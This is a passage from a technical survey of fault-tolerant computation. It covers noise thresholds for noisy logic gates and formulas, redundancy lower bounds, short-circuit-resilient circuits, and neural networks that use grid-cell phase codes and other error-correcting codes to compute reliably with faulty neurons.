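Random crashes destroy much less information than random flips. A gate that errs 10% of the time in both directions passes on at most 64% of the information. If it instead crashes 10% of the time, outputting 0 and never a false 1, then $a=0$ and the formula gives 90%.

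### Adding up the paths

If every gate loses information, a deep circuit can work only by sending each input along many paths. Evans and Schulman showed that the contributions of the paths at most add up:

$$\text{information about } x \text{ in the output} \;\le\; \sum_{\text{paths from } x} (1-2\varepsilon)^{2\,\times\,\text{gates on the path}}.$$

The proof adds the gates one at a time. The bound already holds for each new gate's inputs, and the gate passes on at most a fixed fraction of their information about $x$. Suppose three gates each repeat $x$ and a majority gate combines their outputs, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ throughout, which makes the fraction 0.16. Each of the three paths has two gates and contributes at most $0.16^2 = 0.0256$ bits, so the output carries at most 0.077 bits about $x$. The actual amount is 0.038 bits. A single repeating gate would deliver 0.119 bits, so at this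 noise level the circuit with the majority vote delivers less information than one gate.

Now take a function that depends on $n$ inputs, and a circuit that computes it with an error probability of at most $\delta$. For any one input, it is possible to fix the other inputs so that the function's value depends on this one alone. The output must then carry at least $1-h(\delta)$ bits about it. Adding up this requirement for all $n$ inputs gives a total of $n(1-h(\delta))$ bits, which the paths have to deliver. With $k$-input gates and depth $d$, at most $k^d$ paths lead to the output. If $k(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ is greater than 1, it follows that

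$$n\,(1-h(\delta)) \;\le\; \left(k(1-2\varepsilon)^2\right)^d.$$

If $k(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ is 1 or less, all the paths together deliver at most one bit, however deep the circuit is. That single bit has to serve all $n$ inputs. For a function of 1,000 inputs, the output must then be wrong at least 48% of the time in the worst case, and for a million inputs at least 49.9%. This happens when

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac12\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right),$$

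which is 14.6% for two-input gates and 21.1% for three-input gates. For $k=1$ the limit is zero, which agrees with the memory cell: a chain of one-input gates forgets its input at any noise level. The first proofs of this kind had given a weaker limit of $\frac12 - \frac1{2k}$. According to Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, Pippenger proved it for formulas and Feder extended it to circuits. That put the limits at 25% and 33%.

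Below the limit, the same inequality sets a minimum depth:

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\log\big(n\,(1-h(\delta))\big)}{\log\big(k(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)}.$$

Without noise, a function of $n$ inputs needs a depth of at least $\log n/\log k$, since a shallower circuit can't even connect all the inputs to the output. For large $n$, noise raises this minimum by the following factors:

| Gate error | Two-input gates | Three-input gates |
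|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 5% | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 14% | 19 | 2.5 |
| 20% | impossible | 14 |

At low error rates the required extra depth is small, and known constructions use much more. Pippenger's scheme roughly doubles the depth at a 1.6% error rate, where the bound requires about 6% more. The bound is also relative to $\log n/\log k$, not to the depth the function needs. A computation on 1,000 inputs that already takes 160 layers of two-input gates is far above the minimum of ten, so the theorem doesn't require it to be deeper.

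### Exact thresholds for formulas

The information argument shows that circuits fail above a certain noise level, but not that they work below it. The exact threshold is known in several cases for formulas, which are circuits that never reuse a gate's output. A formula must recompute an intermediate result wherever it is needed, which can make it enormous, but its error probabilities are much easier to calculate.

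The previous section gave Evans and Schulman's thresholds for gates with an odd number of inputs, such as 1/6 for three. For two-input NAND gates the threshold is $(3-\sqrt7)/4$, and a short calculation shows where this odd-looking number comes from. Take many independent copies of a signal, each carrying a 1 with probability $x$, and feed them in pairs to noisy NAND gates. The outputs carry a 1 with probability

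$$f(x) = (1-\varepsilon) - (1-2\varepsilon)\,x^2.$$

Since NAND inverts, a healthy signal alternates between high and low values of $x$ from layer to layer. There is one value $x^*$ that a layer leaves unchanged, and a signal that settles there no longer shows whether it began as a 1 or a 0. Signals stay away from $x^*$ only if the curve is steeper than 1 at that point, so that a small distance from $x^*$ grows at each layer. The slope there has size $2(1-2\varepsilon)x^*$. Setting it to 1, inserting the result into $x^* = f(x^*)$ and writing $v = 1-2\varepsilon$ gives

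$$2v^2 + 2v - 3 = 0, \qquad v = \frac{\sqrt7-1}{2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{3-\sqrt7}{4} \approx 0.0886.$$

This calculation covers only layers of NAND gates that repeat a signal. Evans and Pippenger showed that formulas made of such gates can compute every function up to this noise level. Unger proved that formulas cannot do so above it, even if they use all 16 kinds of two-input gate and their inputs are perfect.

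Unger proves this by tracking the bias of each wire, which is the difference that the input bit makes to the wire's chance of carrying a 0. A gate's output can have a larger bias than either of its inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, an OR gate whose inputs both have a bias of 0.1 and carry a 0 on average 80% of the time has an output bias of 0.128. Unger therefore weights each bias by a function of how often the wire carries a 0. The weighted bias never grows, and it shrinks by at least a fixed factor until it is very small. As a result, any function that such a formula can compute with some fixed bias depends on only a limited number of inputs.

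| Inputs per gate | Threshold for formulas | Limit for all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

At noise rates between the two columns, formulas fail, but nobody has proved that circuits must fail too. Unger conjectures that the threshold for two-input gates is the same for circuits as for formulas. *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors*, by Kalai, Lewko and Rao, described this question as still open in 2012, along with the threshold for gates with an even number of inputs, four or more.

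The positive results assume that all gates fail with exactly the same probability. The negative ones only need each gate to fail with at least the threshold probability, so they also apply to hardware of uneven quality. Using signals with more than two values can raise the threshold. Tan and colleagues use two-input gates with three signal values, where the third marks a detected error. Their circuits compute reliably up to an error rate of 1/6, almost twice the threshold for ordinary two-input gates.

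### How many extra gates

With von Neumann's multiplexing, redundancy grows slowly with the size of the computation. For a circuit of $G$ gates to fail with probability at most $\delta$, each multiplexed gate can fail with probability at most $\delta/G$, which requires bundles of a size proportional to $\log(G/\delta)$.

Dobrushin and Ortyukov proved in 1977 that on the order of $G\log G$ noisy gates always suffice to compute reliably what $G$ perfect gates compute. *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, 1991) reports that Pippenger later showed that a rather broad class of functions needs only a constant-factor increase in gates.

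For other functions the logarithm is unavoidable. The relevant property is sensitivity $s$, the maximum, over all inputs, of the number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone. Parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the $n$ input bits are 1, has sensitivity $n$ because flipping any bit always changes it. AND also has sensitivity $n$, but reaches this maximum only when all its inputs are 1. A table that uses 10 address bits to select one of 1,024 stored bits depends on 1,034 inputs but has a sensitivity of only 11, since flipping a stored bit that the address doesn't select has no effect.

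Gács and Gál (1994), in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, proved that reliably computing a function of sensitivity $s$ takes at least on the order of $s\log s$ gates. Dobrushin and Ortyukov had stated this result in 1977, but Pippenger and colleagues found errors in their proof and gave a new proof that covers parity.

Their proof for parity first moves some of the noise from the gates to the wires. A two-input gate that errs 1% of the time behaves exactly like a somewhat better gate whose input wires each flip with probability $\omega = 0.005$. Suppose input bit $i$ enters the circuit on $m_i$ wires. All of them flip with probability $\omega^{m_i}$, and then even a perfect circuit would get this bit wrong. So the best possible guess at bit $i$ is wrong with probability $p_i \ge \omega^{m_i}$.

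The parity comes out wrong whenever an odd number of these guesses are wrong. If $P$ is the probability of that, then

$$1-2P = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-2p_i) \;\le\; \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-2\omega^{m_i}) \;\le\; \exp\Big(-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega^{m_i}\Big).$$

For a given total number of wires, the last sum is smallest when every input gets the same number $m$. Requiring $P\le\delta$ then gives

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2n/\lambda)}{\ln(1/\omega)}, \qquad \lambda = \ln\frac{1}{1-2\delta}.$$

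With $\omega = 0.005$ and $\delta = 1\%$, each input bit needs at least 2.2 wires on average if there are a thousand inputs, 3.5 if there are a million and 4.8 if there are a billion. Without noise, one wire per input is enough. This minimum under noise grows like $\log n$, so the total number of wires, and with it the number of gates, grows at least like $n\log n$, whereas a noise-free circuit computes parity with $n-1$ two-input gates.

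*Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees* notes that the general theorem also implies that computing the AND or the OR of $n$ bits takes $n\log n$ gates. So even checking whether any of $n$ alarms has gone off requires more than a constant factor of redundancy.

The logarithm can be small in practice. Marculescu (2007), in *Energy Bounds for Fault-Tolerant Nanoscale Designs*, quotes an explicit version of the bound, in which the number of extra gates is at least

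$$\frac{s\log_2 s + 2s\log_2\big(2(1-2\delta)\big)}{k\log_2 t}, \quad t = \frac{\omega^3+(1-\omega)^3}{\omega(1-\omega)}, \quad \omega = \frac{1-\sqrt[k]{1-2\varepsilon}}{2}.$$

One example is a parity circuit with 10 inputs and 21 gates that may be wrong 1% of the time. For two-input gates, the formula gives at least 3.5 extra gates at a gate error rate of 1%, and 6.4 at 10%. These figures are too far below von Neumann's factor of 60,000 to be of much use for estimating how many gates a real design would need, but they do show that the theory doesn't require anything like his level of redundancy.

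The lower bound is also never more than about $n\log n$, however complicated the function is, because sensitivity can't exceed the number of inputs, $n$. If a function of 1,000 bits needs a million gates even without noise, a lower bound of about 10,000 adds nothing. A language model performs billions of operations on a text of a few thousand tokens, so these theorems don't establish whether protecting one requires logarithmic redundancy or only a constant factor.

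### Computing on encoded data

Much of the redundancy in the parity proof comes from reading unprotected inputs. A designer could avoid it by keeping the data in an error-correcting code from start to finish. Such a code stores $b$ data bits in $B$ physical bits so that the data survive some damage. Its rate is $b/B$, and its distance $D$ is the smallest number of positions in which two valid codewords differ. Von Neumann's bundles amount to the simplest code, which repeats every bit. Far better codes exist for storage and communication, with a constant rate and a distance that grows in proportion to $B$.

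In *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits*, Krishna and Zémor (2025) ask whether such codes would also keep the overhead of computation low. They measure a circuit's size by its volume, the number of bits it uses multiplied by the number of time steps. Known constructions turn a circuit of volume $V$ into a fault-tolerant one of volume on the order of $V\log V$. Reducing this to a constant multiple of $V$ requires a code with constant rate, and the small circuits that carry out each operation on the encoded data must have constant depth.

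Their theorem considers an operation that flips one encoded bit if another encoded bit is 1. If every data bit can control such an operation and the circuit for it has a constant depth $\ell$, then

$$b = O\!\left(\frac{B}{D^{1/q}}\right) \quad\text{for some constant } q \text{ with } 1<q\le 2^\ell.$$

As the distance grows, allowing the code to correct more errors, the rate $b/B$ falls towards zero. For $q=2$, raising the distance from 100 to 10,000 lowers the highest rate the formula allows by a factor of ten. The rate falls because a shallow circuit can access a data bit only if a few physical bits are enough to determine it. Krishna and Zémor show that each data bit must then be readable from about $D$ separate groups of at most $q$ physical bits, and codes with this property are known to have poor rates.

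This result is strong in one respect, because it holds under assumptions that favor the designer. The gates are perfect, error correction between steps is free, the input arrives already encoded, and the adversary can only erase stored bits at known positions. But the theorem covers only linear codes and operations that pick out individual bits, and it leaves open the option of deeper circuits. Krishna and Zémor describe it as evidence that constant overhead cannot be achieved.

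### When an adversary chooses the gate

Most of these results assume random faults. If an adversary can choose just one gate and make it output anything, no circuit can guarantee its result, because the adversary will choose the gate that produces the final output, and any redundancy in the rest of the circuit comes before that gate. *Circuits Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Efremenko, Haeupler and colleagues, 2022) starts from this observation. Kalai and colleagues point out that random faults in the final gates also do more harm when a circuit has more outputs. If a circuit has 100 output wires and each final gate errs 1% of the time, all the outputs are correct in only 37% of runs.

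One solution is to trust the final component. If a majority gate is certain to work, then $2e+1$ copies of a circuit mask any $e$ faulty gates in the copies, since each faulty gate can spoil at most one copy and $e+1$ correct copies remain. Replicating the voter still leaves a component that must be trusted, because something has to choose among the voters' outputs. In multiplexing, the trusted component is whatever finally reads the bundle. It can be much smaller than the circuit it protects, so engineers can afford to build it from better parts. Separate checkers in deployed systems rely on the same idea.

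The alternative is to restrict the adversary. Gál and Szegedy let the adversary corrupt gates arbitrarily, but only a small fraction of them in each layer. According to Efremenko and colleagues, the result gives small resilient circuits for functions that depend only on how many input bits are 1, but these circuits may be wrong on many inputs. That would be a serious flaw in a safety mechanism, since an adversary could look for those inputs.

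### Short-circuit faults

Kleitman, Leighton and Ma proposed a more productive restriction, the short-circuit fault, in which a gate outputs the value of one of its inputs instead of computing anything. Haeupler and Resch (2018) explain in *Coding for Interactive Communication with Small Memory and Applications to Robust Circuits* that the problem with the final gate motivated this restriction. The adversary knows the whole circuit and its input, and chooses which gates fail and which of their inputs they pass on. This covers swapping an AND gate for an OR gate. A faulty AND or OR gate still gives the correct output when its inputs agree, so even a faulty final gate does no harm if its inputs are correct and equal.

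Kleitman, Leighton and Ma made any circuit resilient to $e$ such faults by running about $e$ copies and combining them carefully. They also proved that even an AND needs more than a constant number of gates per tolerated fault, which suggests that no circuit can survive faults in a fixed fraction of its gates if those faults can be anywhere. An adversary with that many faults could corrupt every gate on one path from an input to the output, making the output equal to that input. Kalai and colleagues therefore limit the fraction of faulty gates on each path.

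For example, a single gate computing the AND of two bits $x$ and $y$ would fail after one short circuit, so we instead use a tree of AND gates five layers deep, with 31 gates and 32 inputs. Each input position has a five-letter address that lists the left and right turns from the output to that position. The position receives $x$ if its address contains more lefts than rights, and $y$ otherwise.

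Suppose that $x=0$ and $y=1$, so the output should be 0, and that at most two gates on any path are faulty. We walk from the output towards the inputs, going left at each healthy gate and following the input that each faulty gate passes on. At least three of the five turns are lefts, so the walk ends at a copy of $x$, which is 0. Going back up, every healthy AND gate on this path has a 0 among its inputs and outputs 0, and every faulty one passes the 0 along, so the output is correct. The same argument with rights covers $x=1$ and $y=0$, and if $x=y$, all the inputs agree and no short circuit can change the output. The output stays correct even if the adversary corrupts every gate in the two layers nearest the inputs, which contain 24 of the 31 gates.

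For formulas that mix AND and OR gates, Kalai and colleagues use Karchmer and Wigderson's link between formulas and conversations. Alice holds an input on which the function is 0, Bob holds one on which it is 1, and they want to find a position where their inputs differ. They start at the formula's output. At an AND gate, Alice names a branch that is 0 for her input, and at an OR gate, Bob names a branch that is 1 for his. They follow the named branches until they reach a position where their inputs differ. A short-circuited gate corresponds to an altered message whose sender learns of the change. Kalai and colleagues therefore turn the formula into a conversation, make the conversation resistant to altered messages, and turn it back into a formula.

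This yields formulas of polynomial size that tolerate faults in nearly 1/10 of the gates on each path if the gates have two inputs, or nearly 1/6 if they have three. If short circuits occur at random and are rare enough, the chance that such a formula gives a wrong output shrinks as the formula grows, whereas in von Neumann's model it can't fall below $\varepsilon$.

*Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas* (Braverman, Efremenko and colleagues, 2018) raised the tolerable fraction to just under 1/5 and proved that reaching 1/5 requires an exponentially large formula. Part of the gain comes from counting faults on AND and OR gates separately. A faulty AND gate can only turn a 0 into a 1, and a faulty OR gate can only turn a 1 into a 0, so the two kinds of fault don't reinforce each other.

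The impossibility proof describes an attack on a conversation of $r$ messages:

- In the first $2r/5$ messages, one of the players speaks at most $r/5$ times. Say it is Alice. The adversary replaces all her messages with those she would have sent for a different input, chosen so that Bob's replies are the same for two of his possible inputs, $y$ and $y'$.
- In the remainder, suppose that Bob speaks at most $2r/5$ times. The adversary makes his first $r/5$ messages look as if he held $y$, and the others as if he held $y'$. Whichever he really holds, at most $r/5$ of his messages need to change.

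Alice sees the same conversation in both cases, so her answer is wrong in one of them. If Bob speaks more often than that, a similar attack confuses him instead. The players could defend themselves by sending their complete inputs in an error-correcting code, but this would take a much longer conversation, and the size of a formula can grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

General circuits are harder to protect because they reuse intermediate results, and rewriting one as a formula may make it exponentially larger. Efremenko and colleagues avoid this conversion and tolerate faults in 1/51 of the gates on each path, but their method turns a circuit of $G$ gates and depth $d$ into one of size $G^{O(\log d)}$. A circuit with a million gates and a depth of 160 would grow to about $10^{44}$ gates if the hidden constant is 1, which is still far from practical. The researchers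 suspect that some such growth is unavoidable, but proving it would also settle a major open question about whether circuits are more powerful than formulas. When they wrote, nobody had determined the highest fraction of faulty gates that general circuits can tolerate.

The short-circuit model gives positive results because a faulty gate can only output a value that one of its inputs has. None of these guarantees covers an attacker who flips stored bits, as in GPUHammer, because a flipped bit is not the value of some other input. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also restrict faults, by capping what a faulty neuron can transmit.

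## Neural networks designed to compute with faulty neurons

Votes and multiplexing rely on signals with only two valid values, which neurons don't produce. Even so, *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that a network made entirely of unreliable neurons can compute as reliably as desired if the neurons are not too unreliable. The design uses an error-correcting code from the mammalian brain.

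In their model, two things go wrong, both at random and independently. Every neuron adds Gaussian noise to its output, which is a random error drawn from a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. Every synapse (a connection into a neuron) fails with probability $p$, and a failed synapse delivers 0. No neuron may have more than a fixed number of synapses. The theorem is then:

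> There are thresholds $p_0>0$ and $\sigma_0>0$ such that, if $p<p_0$ and $\sigma<\sigma_0$, a network of $O(N\log(N/\varepsilon))$ faulty neurons can simulate any Boolean formula of $N$ gates with an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$.

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in the final result, not the error of a single gate. The logarithm keeps the number of neurons per gate low. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, going from a thousand gates to a million raises it by only a third. Fault tolerance differs from ordinary error correction, where a reliable device repairs unreliable data, because the neurons that correct errors are as faulty as the rest.

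### Why averaging is not enough

If several gates deliver the same bit and each is wrong 10% of the time, a perfect majority vote among five of them is wrong 0.86% of the time, and a vote among nine is wrong 0.09% of the time. Four extra copies therefore cut the error almost tenfold. If $M$ neurons deliver the same number, each with noise $\sigma$, their average still has noise $\sigma/\sqrt M$, so cutting the noise tenfold takes a hundred times as many copies. Getting it down to $\varepsilon$ takes $(\sigma/\varepsilon)^2$ copies, far more than the logarithmic number the theorem allows. Von Neumann's analog bundles had the same problem.

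Averaging also has no fixed levels to return to, so the remaining error passes to the next layer, which adds more.

Zlokapa and colleagues estimate how much restoration helps by comparing two NAND gates that take inputs near −1 (false) or 1 (true) and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to their outputs. One gate restores its inputs by rounding them to −1 or 1 before computing. The other computes the smooth function $(1-x-y-xy)/2$, which agrees with NAND when the inputs are exact but passes on some of their errors. For example, two inputs of 0.9 give −0.805 instead of −1. Formulas made of rounding gates work up to $\sigma\approx0.74$, while formulas made of smooth gates work only up to about 0.34.

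Computer chips rely on the same effect, since their bits are voltages. A logic gate computes and also pulls a sagging voltage back toward one of two levels. McCourt, Fiete and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic*, simulated adders and multipliers at voltages so low that manufacturing differences leave many gates unable to restore the signal. A gate that fails in this way lets the signal sag a little further, but a healthy gate downstream can still repair it. In their simulations, a circuit of $G$ gates that each fail with probability $P$ gives wrong results with a probability of about $\tfrac12 G P^k$, because roughly $k$ neighboring gates have to fail together. At the lowest voltage they tested, $k$ is about 8. For 10,000 gates of which 1% fail, the formula gives $5\times10^{-13}$. The formula is fitted to simulations rather than proved,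 but it suggests that even weak restoration makes a circuit much more reliable if most gates provide it.

### Neurons that drop to zero

Failures that produce a zero are easier to handle than Gaussian noise, because a zero stands out among identical copies. Zlokapa and colleagues consider ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron fails with probability $p$, and a failed neuron outputs 0. They run three copies of each neuron and take the median. If the correct value is 0.8 and one copy has failed, the median of 0.8, 0 and 0.8 is 0.8, whereas the average would be 0.53.

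Four ReLU neurons can compute the median of three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, as long as none is negative:

$$x=\text{ReLU}(a-b),\quad y=\text{ReLU}(c-a+x),\quad z=\text{ReLU}(b-c+x),$$
$$\text{median}=\text{ReLU}(a+b-c+y-z).$$

These four neurons can fail too, so the construction is recursive, like von Neumann's. The designer replaces every neuron, including those that compute medians, with a triplicated version of itself, then repeats the process on the resulting network. In simulations, each round lowers the error as long as $p$ is below about 3.7%.

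This scheme fails under Gaussian noise. If the three copies output 0.78, 0.83 and 0.81, the median is 0.81, and nothing indicates that the intended value was 0.80.

### Storing a number as phases

The solution comes from grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced places. Different groups have different spacings. Each group shows only where the animal is within one interval of its spacing, as a minute hand shows the minute but not the hour. Together, the groups can identify a single place.

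To encode a number $x$ in this way, choose $M$ whole numbers $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_M$, called moduli, no two of which share a factor. For each modulus, store the phase

$$\phi_j = \frac{x}{\lambda_j} \bmod 1,$$

which is the fractional part of $x/\lambda_j$. With the moduli 3, 4 and 5, the number 7 has the phases 0.33, 0.75 and 0.40. By the Chinese remainder theorem, every whole number from 0 to 59 has a different set of phases. The code uses only a few of these numbers, so that their phases are far apart. In this example, the only legitimate values are 0, 7 and 14.

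Suppose that noise has changed the phases of 7 to 0.40, 0.70 and 0.45. The decoder gives each legitimate value a score,

$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\cos\!\left[2\pi\left(\frac{x}{\lambda_j}-\phi_j\right)\right],$$

and picks the highest. Each cosine is 1 if the phase fits perfectly and −1 if it is half a period off.

| Value | Phase for 3 | Phase for 4 | Phase for 5 | Score for the noisy phases |
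|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.07 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 2.82 |
| 14 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.38 |

The value 7 wins clearly, and the decoder outputs exactly 7. All three phases were wrong, yet no error remains.

The cosine also limits the damage that any one phase can do. In this example, if two phases are exact, the third can take any value, as in a Byzantine fault, without changing the result. This is because one cosine can favor a wrong value over the right one by at most 2, and two exact phases favor the right value by at least 2.19. If the other two phases are also noisy, the decoder may fail. For example, with phases of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85, it would pick 14 instead of 7. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui have to assume a cap on what a faulty neuron can transmit, but here the decoder itself caps the effect of each phase. It can't protect against a Byzantine fault in its own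 output neurons, however.

In the network, one layer computes the sine and cosine of each phase. The next has one neuron for each legitimate value, with weights chosen so that its weighted sum equals the score. These neurons apply a step function, which outputs 1 if the score exceeds a cutoff and 0 otherwise, so normally only one of them fires. This step makes the signal discrete again. All these neurons are noisy as well, so decoding sometimes fails. More moduli make failure rarer, because the score of the right value grows in proportion to $M$ while the random variation grows only like $\sqrt M$. The number of moduli required is about

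$$M \approx e^{a\sigma^2}(1+2\sigma^2)\log(1/\varepsilon),$$

where $a$ depends on the design of the network and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error probability of one decoding step. The factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is the exponential error suppression that averaging lacks.

### Computing inside the code

The network designed by Zlokapa and colleagues can compute with numbers as well as store them, because adding two numbers also adds their phases. It represents false as 0 and true as 7. To combine two coded bits, it adds their phases for each modulus and drops the whole-number part. For two true bits, the sums are 0.67, 1.50 and 0.80, and dropping the 1 from 1.50 leaves the phases of 14. The combined number is 0 if neither bit is true, 7 if one is, and 14 if both are.

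The decoder identifies which of the three sums it has received, and the neuron that fires writes new phases through its outgoing weights. Those weights determine the gate:

| Decoded sum | AND writes | OR writes | XOR writes | NAND writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 14 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The output is again a set of phases, with noise from only the last few neurons, and can go straight into the next gate. Each gate restores the signal and computes in the same step, whereas von Neumann put separate restoring organs after each executive organ.

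The grid code can't reliably correct failed synapses, so they need another layer of protection. Zlokapa and colleagues treat the whole neural NAND gate as one unreliable component and connect many of these gates using Evans and Pippenger's formula construction, which works as long as each gate errs less than about 8.9% of the time. The network is therefore fault-tolerant for every combination of $\sigma$ and $p$ that keeps the neural NAND gate's error rate below this threshold.

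### How much noise the construction tolerates

To test the formula for $M$, Zlokapa and colleagues simulated a network that multiplies two-bit numbers using six AND gates and two XOR gates. The number of neurons it needed grew with the noise and the required reliability, as predicted. They then mapped the error rate of the neural NAND gate for different values of $\sigma$ and $p$ and found a sharp boundary between values where enough neurons can make computations of any length reliable and values where the construction fails.

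A grid code of reasonable size tolerates little noise on its own. By the paper's formula for the NAND gate, raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the required number of moduli by about 300. Brains have only around ten moduli, but they repeat each one 1,000 to 10,000 times. Averaging over $R$ repetitions reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt R$, which the grid code can tolerate. Averaging would fail without the grid code because longer computations require ever greater precision, but with the code it only has to reduce the noise to a fixed level.

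With 10 moduli and 3,000 repetitions of each, the tolerated region extends to about $\sigma=1.4$ and $p=0.7$, for signals between 0 and 1. The network can tolerate a failure rate above one half because a failed synapse delivers nothing instead of a wrong value. If 70% of 3,000 synapses fail, about 900 still work, give or take 25, and the next neuron divides the total by the expected fraction of working synapses. The designer has to know $p$ in advance to set this divisor.

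Zlokapa and colleagues estimate that real neurons have $\sigma\approx0.5$ and $p\approx0.5$, which lies inside the region. This doesn't mean that the brain computes this way, because the estimate combines measurements of spike variability and synaptic failure with a circuit that nobody has observed. They acknowledge that only experiments could settle the question. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (Whitehouse, Zenginoğlu and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem to support an analogy between neural populations and the codes that protect quantum computers, but it too offers simplified models and no new evidence that the brain computes with such a code.

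With 10 moduli and 3,000 repetitions, the construction uses 30,000 neurons to hold the phases of a single bit. The constants hidden in the $O$ notation can be large even for ordinary logic gates. *Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design* (Tan and Chuang, 2023) calculates them for formulas made of NAND gates that err 0.5% of the time. The code needs about $279\log(1/\varepsilon)$ wires per bit with two layers of error correction after each gate, and about $11.4\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with four. For an error probability of one in a billion, that is roughly 5,800 or 240 wires, so the choice of correcting circuit can affect the number of wires more than the logarithm does.

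### Codes around and between layers

Other designers mostly keep the network's structure and add redundancy to its signals or weights. The simplest example is in *CodNN* (Raviv, Jain and colleagues, 2020), which considers neurons whose inputs and weights are all −1 or 1 and whose output is the sign of the weighted sum. Suppose a neuron computes the sign of $x_1+x_2-x_3$. This sum can be 1 or −1, so losing one input can leave it at zero. Adding a fourth input, the product $r=x_1x_2x_3$, which is the parity of the other three, changes the sum to $x_1+x_2-x_3+r$. The new sum is always 2 or −2, with the same sign as before. Losing any one input changes it by only 1, so the output stays correct.

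One parity bit per layer protects all the neurons in the next layer in this way, whereas replication would have to double the number of inputs. This guarantee is stronger than the theorem because it holds even if an adversary chooses which synapse to cut, and because it applies to networks that are already trained, as long as their values are binary. However, it covers only one lost synapse per neuron. It doesn't cover an input that flips its sign, which changes the sum by 2 and can bring it to zero. If a neuron crashes, the gate that computes the parity loses the same input, so the parity bit may be useless too.

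*A blueprint for precise and fault-tolerant analog neural networks* (Demirkiran, Nair and colleagues, 2023) protects every matrix multiplication, the operation that accounts for most of a network's computation, with an error-correcting code. The method replaces each whole number with its remainders under several coprime moduli. Analog hardware multiplies and adds the remainders separately, and a digital circuit reassembles the result. With $k$ more moduli than needed to represent the result, the circuit can detect up to $k$ wrong remainders and correct up to $k/2$, rounded down. The code is closely related to the grid code, but it works on exact remainders instead of noisy phases.

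They also simulated how many uncorrected errors a network can tolerate. ResNet50, an image classifier, computes 29.4 million partial results per image, and its accuracy only began to suffer at around 4.5 errors per 100,000 results, or about 1,300 errors per image. BERT-Large, a language model for answering questions, tolerated even more. A code can therefore leave many errors uncorrected if only average accuracy matters, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

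Networks can also carry redundancy in their weights. *Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) slightly adjusts the weights of a trained layer until they satisfy a set of linear equations. One equation makes the last neuron's weights the negative sum of all the other neurons' weights, so that the layer's outputs add up to zero before the activation function. If an error changes outputs of 2, −5 and 3 to 7, −5 and 3, the sum becomes 5, which reveals the error. A solver then searches for the smallest change to the weights that satisfies all the equations again. On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, this worked for up to 210 randomly placed errors among the roughly 200,000 weights of the first layer. The method adds no weights, but the equations restrict the values that the existing ones can take.

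Both schemes depend on a reliable decoder, which is the digital circuit in one and the solver in the other. *CodeNet* (2019) trains networks without this assumption, allowing errors in encoding and decoding as well. In that respect it is closer to the theorem, in which any neuron can be faulty.

### From designed networks to learned ones

The theorem starts from a Boolean formula. A formula for two-bit multiplication is easy to write, but nobody can write one for refusing harmful requests, which is why developers train models to do it. A designer could instead translate a trained model's arithmetic into gates, but the resulting formula might be exponentially larger than the model because formulas can't reuse intermediate results.

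Protecting a trained network neuron by neuron would avoid the formula. Zlokapa and colleagues analyze such a construction for ReLU neurons with normally distributed weights. The weights have to be whole numbers, and the decoder needs one neuron for every value that the weighted sum can take. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs of 8 bits each and weights that average 30 in size, that is nearly 8 million decoder neurons. Noise tolerance suffers as well. The constant in the formula for $M$ is

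$$a = 4\pi^2\left(1+\tfrac13 S m\alpha^2\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of decoder neurons, $m$ the number of inputs and $\alpha$ the typical size of a weight. Since the number of moduli grows like $e^{a\sigma^2}$, a large neuron tolerates almost no noise. The NAND gate avoids this problem because it has two inputs and three decoder neurons.

In all of this, a designer sets the weights. Gradient descent might find similar codes, and there is some evidence that it does. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, studied networks trained to add two numbers $i$ and $j$ and give the remainder after division by $n$. They model the network's score for each possible answer $k$ as

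$$\sum_{\ell}\cos\!\left[\frac{2\pi f_\ell}{n}(k-i-j)\right],$$

which has the same form as the score in the grid code. In networks with more than one hidden layer or with learned representations of the inputs, the number of frequencies $f_\ell$ grows with $\log n$, and more frequencies widen the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. A wider gap should help against noise too, although the study was about how the networks compute and not how they withstand faults. Remainders are also the task itself here, so a periodic code is less surprising than it would be elsewhere. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as helices, which are also periodic, and suggests checking whether they contain error-correcting codes like the one in the theorem.

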